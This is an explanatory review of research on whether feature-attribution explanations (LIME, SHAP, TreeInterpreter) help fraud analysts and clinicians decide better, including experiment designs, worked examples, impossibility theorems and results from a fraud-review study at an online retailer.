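# Do explanations of a model's predictions improve the decisions of the people who use them? Evidence from fraud review, reviewer assignment and related tasks

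## Deciding with a model's score, and how to test whether an explanation helps

Many organisations let a machine-learning model score their cases and leave the doubtful ones to a person, as in fraud review at an online shop. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) studies one such shop, where a model gives every order a fraud score between 0 and 1,000. The shop automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Orders in between, in what the company calls the review band, go to a human analyst. For an order that scores 560, for example, the analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's rough location and device, and the card's history. They can approve the order, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who takes longer and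 may contact the customer.

Suppose the same screen has one addition, a small box listing six facts about the order. Facts in red raised the score, such as a shipping address far from the billing address, and facts in green lowered it, such as a long history of ordinary purchases. Producing boxes like this is a large part of explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output.

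Explanations usually don't make an analyst's decisions much better or faster. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons with 7,706 participants and found that people did only slightly better with explanations than with AI support alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that explanations slowed fraud analysts down and did not improve their decisions. One exception is detecting deceptive text, where *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports reliable gains.

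### What the six reasons are

The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the order's data. It is called a black-box model because nobody can follow its calculation by reading it. It therefore needs a separate explanation, unlike a short linear formula, where a reader can see what each input contributes.

A post-hoc explanation of a prediction comes from a separate method, applied after training, that leaves the model unchanged. For a company already using a model, this is the convenient option and sometimes the only one. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first fraud experiment at this retailer. They had to use post-hoc explanations because they did not have permission to alter the retailer's model.

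The coloured box shows a feature attribution, a type of post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. From 111 inputs, Jesus and colleagues showed the analysts the six with the largest numbers, ignoring sign. They put these into plain language and used colour to show whether each input raised or lowered the prediction. The methods that compute the numbers are called explainers, and they can produce different reasons for the same order. The fraud experiments used LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

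An attribution shows how a feature affected the model's score. A red mark beside the shipping address means that the address raised the score, whether or not it is good evidence of fraud. When the model is wrong about an order, the six reasons listed in the box are reasons for a wrong score.

Researchers have hoped that the box would help in three ways. It might direct the analyst to the part of a detailed order page that matters. It might also show when to override the model. For example, if the score rests mostly on a strange shipping address that the analyst recognises as a parcel-collection point, the analyst can discount the score. Without such a check, people risk overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) measures overreliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions on which the person also decides wrongly. Finally, the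 box might save time, because the analyst need not search the whole page.

These hopes partly conflict. An analyst who uses the reasons to check the model has to read them and compare them with the order, which takes longer than trusting the score alone.

People also use explanations to audit a model, debug it and contest decisions, but experiments on decision accuracy do not test how well explanations work for these purposes.

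### Three kinds of evaluation

Researchers have meant quite different things when they say an explanation works. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher instead computes a formal property of the explanation, such as fidelity (how closely it matches the model's behaviour) or sparsity (how few inputs it uses). These tests are inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question, when a method was immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

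In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they get a case and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they identify what would have to change in the case for the model to give a different answer. Lay people can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit many participants at modest cost.

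Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to people who do the job and tests whether they do it better. For a diagnostic model, those people are doctors making diagnoses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how well results from the simpler tests carry over to tests of real decisions. The evidence since then is discouraging. In the longer 2022 preprint of their fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real decision. It is easy to see why in fraud review. Forward simulation tests whether a person can guess the model's output, but the analyst already has the output on the screen and needs to know whether the order is fraudulent.

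Researchers don't always run the realistic test, mostly because it takes too many resources. Johnson describes application-grounded evaluation as a gold standard that many researchers cannot reach because they lack experts, money or time. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the fraud analysts had to leave their daily work to take part. Even a study with real experts can fail to show whether an explanation helps. Amarasinghe and colleagues say a convincing study needs the real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants; real data; real users; and a design that isolates what the explanation contributed. A well-known study in anaesthesiology is an example of a design that falls short.

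### Why an experiment needs three arms

An arm is one condition of an experiment. Write *A* for people's average result when they see only the case data, *B* for their result with the data and the model score, and *C* for their result with data, score and explanation. Then

*C* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*).

*B* − *A* is the effect of the score, and *C* − *B* is the added effect of the explanation. Measuring the added effect requires a score-only arm, which provides *B*. An experiment with only *A* and *C* measures the sum of the two effects and can't separate them.

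Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) ran a two-arm experiment of this kind, reported in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. The team built a system called Prescience that predicts the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen, and lists the factors behind each prediction, such as a high body mass index or a low volume of air per breath. They had reason to add the list because, according to a University of Washington account, the anaesthesiologists had said that a prediction alone did not satisfy them and that they wanted to know the reasons for it.

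In the 2017 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists. In 198 tasks, the doctors saw the case as it stood before surgery and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the operation. In 523 more, they estimated the risk for the next five minutes. Each doctor had the predictions and explanations for about half of the tasks and only the patient data for the rest. The team scored the estimates by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it; guessing gives 0.5.

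| Task | Doctors with data only | Doctors with prediction and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors did better with Prescience, but a doctor who always copied the model's number and ignored the reasons would have scored 0.83 before surgery (last column). The prediction alone could therefore account for the whole improvement and more. The experiment had no arm in which doctors saw only the score. If such an arm had scored 0.70, the explanation would have added 0.06, and if it had scored 0.80, the explanation would have made the doctors' predictions worse. The results are compatible with either, and Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same objection. Lundberg and colleagues also found that when the doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were more often wrong than right. We would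 expect the opposite if the reasons showed doctors when to override the model.

The data-only arm also matters, because a score can mislead people into doing worse than they would without it. An explanation that repairs half of that damage would look helpful compared with the score-only arm, even though people would do best with the data alone. The analysts' average accuracy in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues roughly followed this pattern.

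Later work more often keeps the comparisons separate. Haag compares explained AI support with no support and, separately, with AI support alone, and the gain is small only in the second comparison. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a dataset with expert dermatologists, in which AI advice with an explanation did no better than AI advice alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who do not. This equals *C* − *B* if the people without the explanation still see the model's prediction.

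### What the experiments measure

*A*, *B* and *C* can be any measure of how well people did, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. For example, suppose two analysts each receive the same 100 orders, of which 15 are fraudulent, the share in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment. One analyst declines 20 orders, 9 of them fraudulent. The other approves everything without looking.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | Analyst who declines 20 | Analyst who approves all |
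|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 83% | 85% |
| Recall | Frauds declined ÷ all frauds | 60% | 0% |
| False positive rate | Legitimate orders declined ÷ all legitimate orders | 13% | 0% |

When fraud is rare, an analyst who approves every order without reviewing it can have higher accuracy than one who looks for fraud. Accuracy therefore means little without recall (the share of fraud the analyst catches) and the false positive rate (the share of honest customers the analyst turns away). None of the three measures reflects the amount of money at stake in an order.

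Jesus and colleagues chose these measures partly because their denominators depend only on the sample. The researchers fix the sample in advance, so they could work out beforehand how many orders they needed. The denominator of precision, the share of declined orders that are fraudulent, depends instead on how many orders the analyst declines.

They also recorded decision time, since explanations should speed people up if they point to the right facts. This measure is noisy because a slow connection or a distraction lengthens it. After each explained case, they asked the analysts to rate from 1 to 5 whether the explanation covered all the relevant information, whether it helped them decide faster, and whether it was useful for the decision. These self-reported ratings show how people feel about an explanation, but they are poor evidence that it improves their decisions. In the later fraud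 experiment, the analysts reported more confidence with explanations, but their decisions were no better.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people, though the best-known figure probably understates how often they do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had terms for testing with people. The team read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run some kind of human evaluation, which is 54% of the papers they kept and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

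The arithmetic is right, but the filter is narrow. A title or abstract passes only if it has a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "experiment" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" fails. The abstracts of both fraud experiments also fail, although both experiments showed explanations to professional analysts. The starting pool is also very broad, and includes some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery without claiming that they help a decision-maker.

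Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search needs refining, but note that even if it undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated with users. One in five seems the better estimate for papers that propose a new method, though it is still low for a field that is meant to help people understand models.

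Many of the human evaluations that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some others relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Experiments that measure decisions are even scarcer. Haag could include only 27 articles in a meta-analysis of performance on classification tasks.

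## How LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter produce the reasons that users see

LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each divide a model's score among its inputs, but they use different rules. An invented order illustrates how much the rule matters. The order is unusual in two ways, because the account is new and the shipping address does not match the billing address. The model gives it a score of 610. Suppose that no other input affects the score and that the averages are as follows.

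| Facts known about the order | Average model score |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| New account | 540 |
| Address mismatch | 520 |
| Both | 610 |

The new account alone adds 40 points, and the mismatch alone adds 20. Together they add 110, so 50 points come from the combination. The model doesn't determine how to divide those 50 points between the two facts, and the three explainers divide them differently.

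### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their idea was that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. It explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of facts that can be on or off, such as the presence of a word in a text.
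2. Make thousands of altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of facts.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear formula to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

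$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate formula from the set of linear formulas $G$, $x$ is the case, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the copy's list of ons and offs. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the formula's weighted squared error. The weight $\pi_x$ falls as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. The term $\Omega$ rules out any formula with more than a chosen number of facts.

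For the invented order, suppose that LIME makes equal numbers of copies with both facts, only the new account, only the mismatch and neither fact, and that each group's average score matches the table. Suppose also that copies with both facts have a weight of 1, those with one fact 0.5 and those with neither 0.2. The best-fitting formula then starts at 475 and adds 75 for the new account and 55 for the mismatch. The total is 605 rather than the model's 610 because a formula that only adds cannot reproduce the extra increase when the two facts occur together. If all copies had equal weight, the attributions would be 65 and 45. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case.

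Because LIME chooses its copies at random, a second run on the same order can give different numbers. Jesus and colleagues could use the other two explainers with their default settings but had to adjust LIME. They fixed its random seed, set the number of copies to 5,000 and gave it 100,000 past transactions so it could learn what values each input usually takes.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a case's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players.

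SHAP measures how the expected score changes as the facts about the order are revealed one at a time. If the new account comes first, it raises the score from 500 to 540, a change of 40. If it comes after the mismatch, it raises the score from 520 to 610, a change of 90. SHAP averages the two changes and gives the new account 65. The mismatch adds 20 when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, so it gets 45. The two attributions sum to 110, the difference between the average score of 500 and this order's score of 610. Together, the two facts add 50 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 50 points equally between them.

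With more inputs there are more sequences, and the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected score given only those inputs. The term in square brackets is the change in expected score when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half.

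Lundberg and Lee justified this rule by proving that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The attributions must add up to the score (local accuracy), an absent input must get an attribution of zero (missingness), and an input's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more (consistency). LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both, but Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights with which LIME's regression returns the Shapley values.

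The formula is impractical to compute directly for the retailer's model, because 111 inputs have more than 10³³ subsets. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an algorithm, Tree SHAP, that computes the exact values for models made of decision trees without listing the subsets. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. When a tree tests an input that is still unknown, Tree SHAP follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. Jesus and colleagues used Tree SHAP.

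### TreeInterpreter

TreeInterpreter works only on tree-based models. Ando Saabas explained the method in the blog post *Why model interpretation?*, which opens with a fraud analyst who wants to know why a random forest flagged a transaction. The paper *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) also developed feature contributions for random forests.

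Each node of a decision tree has an average outcome, calculated from the training cases that reached it. As a case moves down the tree, this average changes at each split, and TreeInterpreter credits the change to the input that the split tested. It adds up each input's credits along the path, then averages these totals over all the trees in the forest. The prediction is again an exact sum, made up of a "bias" (the average at the top of the tree) and one contribution per input, according to the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

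Suppose a tree splits on the account first. The invented order's score then rises from 500 to 540 at the first split and from 540 to 610 at the second, so the new account gets 40 points and the mismatch gets 70. Whichever fact the tree tests last gets all 50 disputed points. If the tree tested the address first, the mismatch would get 20 and the account 90.

| Explainer | Starting value | New account | Address mismatch | Total |
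|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 475 | +75 | +55 | 605 |
| SHAP | 500 | +65 | +45 | 610 |
| TreeInterpreter | 500 | +40 | +70 | 610 |

SHAP and TreeInterpreter both account for the 110 points, but they rank the reasons in opposite order.

Lundberg and colleagues regard TreeInterpreter's rule as a defect because it considers the inputs in only one order, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. Their example is a tree that predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the tree tests fever first, TreeInterpreter attributes 20 to fever and 40 to cough for a patient with both. In a second model, a cough always adds 10 points, and the tree tests cough first. Cough matters more in this model, but TreeInterpreter's attribution for it falls from 40 to 25, while SHAP's rises from 30 to 35.

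*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found that this bias is systematic, with splits near the top of a tree getting much less credit than splits near the bottom. A forest reduces the bias because its trees test the inputs in different orders, but nothing guarantees that those orders balance out.

### From attributions to a display

The fraud analysts saw only the six largest of the 111 attributions. Jesus and colleagues converted the values into familiar units, such as days instead of seconds. They also used the same red and green box for all three explainers so that differences in layout would not affect the analysts.

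The contributions in the shortened list no longer add up to the full total. Six red reasons might add 60 points while the 105 inputs outside the box subtract 40, but the analyst would see only the six red reasons. Shortening the list also means that small differences in the numbers can change which reasons appear. If the box had room for only one reason, SHAP would show the new account for the invented order, while TreeInterpreter would show the address mismatch.

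For text, the inputs are usually words, and the display colours them in place. Ribeiro and colleagues used green and magenta to mark the words that pointed to each class in a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The model was right on 94% of new posts from the same collection, but the coloured words in one post included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The colours made it easy to see that the model had learned a quirk of the collection. It is harder for a fraud analyst to spot a wrong prediction from its reasons, because a new account or a distant shipping address is a sensible reason whether or not the order is fraudulent.

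### How the explainers differed on the same fraud cases

Jesus and colleagues ran all three explainers on the transactions in their 2021 experiment and compared the six reasons each one listed. The model was the same throughout, so every difference between the lists came from the explainers.

| | LIME | SHAP | TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that appeared in at least one list | 34 of 111 | 89 of 111 | 107 of 111 |

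LIME's lists were much more repetitive. Its most common input appeared for 89.7% of the transactions, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. A reason given for nine in ten transactions can hardly help an analyst tell them apart, and the analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them work faster. The repetition does not prove that LIME was wrong, because an accurate list would also keep repeating an input if the model relied on it for most transactions.

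On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six reasons, LIME and SHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%, or between one and two reasons out of six. Two random lists would share about 5%, so the overlap was well above chance for all three pairs. But an analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would see mostly different reasons for the same score.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found a similar contrast when it compared explanations across models that predict about equally well, instead of across cases. With SHAP, 10–12% of model pairs disagreed about the top inputs, and with LIME almost none did. This uniformity is not limited to the fraud data, since LIME named the same top input for all 27 models on practically every case in wine-quality data.

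### What an attribution does not say

An attribution describes the model's score, whether or not that score is correct. It cannot show what causes fraud, because the model learned from past orders which facts tend to go with fraud. For example, a new account may raise the score, but opening one does not make a customer commit fraud.

An input can get a large attribution without having any link to fraud. Suppose that fraud and the holiday season both raise the number of recent purchases on a card, but fraud is equally common all year. A good model will lower its fraud score in December to correct for the extra holiday purchases. The explanation then shows the date in green, as if December orders were safer, although they are as risky as any others. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP and LIME among the methods that give weight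 to suppressors.

An attribution also doesn't give the score that the order would get if an input changed. Suppose the analyst recognises the shipping address as a parcel-collection point and wants to discount the mismatch. The analyst then needs the order's score with a matching address. Say that 30% of orders from new accounts have mismatched addresses. The average of 540 for new accounts combines those orders, which score 610, with the other 70%, which must score 510. A matching address would therefore lower this order's score by 100 points, and none of the three explainers gives that number. SHAP's 45 points come from comparing knowing about the mismatch with not knowing about it, so subtracting them from 610 gives 565 rather than the score for a matching address.

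*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, says that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen set of comparison cases. Interpreting attributions as causal requires further assumptions, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

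### The impossibility theorem

For a broad class of methods and models, an explanation is not guaranteed to show even the direction of a change, such as whether the score would rise or fall if the account were older. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which PNAS published in 2024.

The theorem applies to methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases such as the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

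Now let a user choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case as one input changes, with only the attributions to go on. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem is that every possible way of reading the attributions has

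$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so the user can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

Two conditions apply besides completeness and linearity. First, the input must vary over a continuous range around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near the case with any simple piecewise linear shape further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

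The proof works because an input's attribution depends on distant baseline cases as well as on the model's behavior near the case being explained. If a model's score rises with the input near the case, one can change the model only far from the case and give the input any attribution, such as 30. One can do the same with a model whose score falls with the input near the case. A user who sees an attribution of 30 therefore cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

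This is a worst-case result, and real models are not built to deceive anyone, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but not reliably, and no method did well on images. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* reports less severe failures. In its test of how pairs of models respond when inputs change, about 14% of the pairs broke the expected pattern for each method.

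The theorem doesn't strictly cover the retailer's random forest either, because its score changes in steps and the proof requires models whose scores can slope. Linear models are also exempt, and the usual methods recover their behaviour correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: running the model again with the input changed. For the invented order, one extra run with a matching address would return 510. Broader questions need more runs. The researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch, without false alarms, over 90% of the cases in which a fairly smooth model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs.

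### Later theory

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, have a result about decision trees that is closer to the retailer's case. They start with all the models of a given kind that would give a case the score it received, and an explanation rules some of them out. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels. They found that SHAP explanations are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. They extend this conclusion to random forests, which usually contain deep trees.

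They propose supplying information beyond a single explanation. A developer could disclose how simple or stable the model is, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. But the result concerns what someone can learn about the model, so a list of reasons might still draw an analyst's attention to something useful in the order.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues requires a rich class of models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs can also fail for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups of inputs. In the example of the invented order, a single attribution of 110 to both facts together would remove the dispute over 50 points.

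### Disagreement between explainers, and between models

Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Practitioners tend to settle such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb, according to the review of this research in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026).

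They probably could not do better, because the explainers measure different things. Each of the three rows in the table for the invented order is correct by the rules of the method that produced it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) attributes the disagreement partly to the fact that a model's decision generally has no "true internal reason" for an explainer to find. This also allows abuse, because a company could pick whichever explanation suits it.

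*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a training method that lets developers control how much a model's explainers disagree. Reducing the disagreement would spare users confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be misleading. The method also requires changing the model, which Jesus and colleagues had no permission to do.

Explanations can also disagree when the explainer stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models with equivalent predictions, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three SHAP inputs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Tree SHAP gave identical results each time it ran on the same model and case, so random noise did not cause these differences.

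In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and put every input in a definite place all at once. In a lender's model, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so which one ranks higher can depend on the random seed used in training. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings cover importance across a whole dataset, not for single cases. The imbalance in importance between correlated inputs is also milder in random forests than in models that build their trees one after another.

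They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. This gives a stable ranking of how much each input affects predictions across those models, but the score an analyst sees when reviewing an order comes from only one of them.

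## The first experiment with fraud analysts

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues published the first experiment on explanations with the retailer's fraud analysts. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-prevention software. They had access to the model that scored the retailer's live orders and to three professional analysts who already knew the review system well.

The retailer uses the model's score to approve or decline most orders without an analyst. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that, of 231,362 orders from September to November 2019, the retailer automatically approved 82.1% and declined 3.2%, which leaves at most 14.7% for the review band. Analysts also see some orders from outside the band, because the retailer's own rules send certain orders to review whatever their score. The experiment used only orders from the band, where the model's predictions are least certain.

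### How the experiment worked

The team drew 1,300 orders from November 2019, all with a known outcome. The analysts reviewed them in three stages:

1. For 200 orders, they saw only the order's data.
2. For another 200, they saw the data and the model score.
3. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and a box with six reasons. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each supplied the reasons for 300 of these orders.

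The design therefore had a score-only arm, which the anaesthesiology experiment lacked. Each analyst reviewed an equal share of every sample, including 100 orders per explainer. All three also reviewed a small common set of orders so that the team could measure how often the analysts agreed.

Jesus and colleagues ran the stages in this order so that the analysts could get used to each new piece of information before receiving the next. But this meant that the analysts had the most practice by the time they saw explanations, so practice could partly explain any improvement from the second stage to the third.

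The task also differed from the analysts' normal work. The team selected orders so that about half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of orders in the review band. The analysts could also only approve or decline an order, and couldn't pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague.

The team used the results of the first two stages to calculate that the third stage needed 300 orders per explainer. This sample was meant to give them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points, so they could easily miss a much smaller effect. They counted a result as significant if its p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect) was below 0.10. Many fields use a stricter threshold of 0.05.

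### Results

| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
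| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

The clearest effect was on speed. The score cut the mean decision time by a quarter, from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds (p < 0.01). Analysts were also significantly faster with explanations from any of the explainers than with data alone, but their speed with explanations did not differ significantly from their speed with the score alone. Among the explainers, TreeInterpreter led to faster decisions than LIME (p < 0.01) and SHAP (p = 0.091).

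The score also lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08), a drop that is significant at the study's 10% level but not at 5%. Adding any of the three explainers recovered 5.5 to 8.7 of those points, but none of these gains over the score-only arm was significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explainers, and there were no significant differences in recall or the false positive rate.

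The analysts caught little fraud in every arm. About half of the orders were fraudulent, but the analysts declined only 19–25% of all orders. With data alone, they declined 50 of 200 orders, 33 of them correctly, and approved 59 fraudulent ones. They were probably used to approving most orders because, in their normal work, most orders in the band are legitimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have performed worse because the sample contained much more fraud than they expected.

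Because the analysts approved most orders, their accuracy depended heavily on how many frauds happened to be in each sample. The sampling aimed for half, but the published rates imply that 46% of the orders in the data-only arm were fraudulent and 53% in the score-only arm. That alone would lower accuracy in the score-only arm. The accuracy each arm would have had with equal numbers of frauds and honest orders is the average of its recall and the share of honest orders it approved:

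| What the analysts saw | Reported accuracy | Accuracy with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 59.5% |

This correction reduces the damage from the score from 11 points to about 7, and the explainers' gains over the score-only arm to between 4 and 7 points. It doesn't change the ranking of the arms. Even with the correction, decisions in the score-only arm were hardly better than guesses, since the analysts declined 25% of the frauds and 20% of the honest orders.

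### Agreement and ratings

Jesus and colleagues expected extra information to bring the analysts' decisions closer together. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance. With data alone, a pair of analysts agreed on 76.7% of the shared orders, for a kappa of 0.41. With the score, they agreed on 63.3%, for a kappa of −0.02. That is about the agreement expected by chance, because the analysts approved about 77% of orders, and two people who each approved 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time.

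Agreement was higher with every explainer than with the score alone, and highest with LIME, at 84.6%. But the shared orders made up only about 12.5% of each stage, or roughly 25 orders in each of the first two, so a few different decisions could change these figures. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the shared set was too small. High agreement also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because all three analysts can approve the same fraudulent order.

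In the ratings after each explained order, the analysts mostly chose neutral answers and almost never the extremes. TreeInterpreter got the most favourable ratings. LIME scored significantly worse than both of the others on whether the explanation had helped the analysts decide faster (p < 0.01), which fits the recorded times, since LIME was also the slowest. The three explainers differed significantly as a group on whether the explanation had been useful for the decision, but no two of them did when compared as a pair. There was no significant difference on whether the explanation covered all the relevant information (p = 0.238). The analysts answered these questions only for orders with an explanation, so the ratings can't show whether they felt better informed than with the score alone.

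### How uncertain the gain from explanations is

The gains from explanations were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. The largest gain was SHAP's, at 8.7 points over the score-only arm. If every decision counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about zero to almost 18 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with one large enough to undo all the harm from the score. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a true gain of 7 points more than half the time.

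All three explainers beat the score-only arm on accuracy, recall and the false positive rate, but these nine comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 200 or so decisions as their baseline. If the analysts happened to get an unusually hard batch of orders in the second stage, or were still learning how to interpret the score, every explainer would look good by comparison. A hard batch would also exaggerate the harm from the score.

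The experiment also had only three analysts. They were experienced professionals, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with online volunteers, but one analyst's odd habits could affect a third of the decisions in any arm.

### Why a score can make decisions worse

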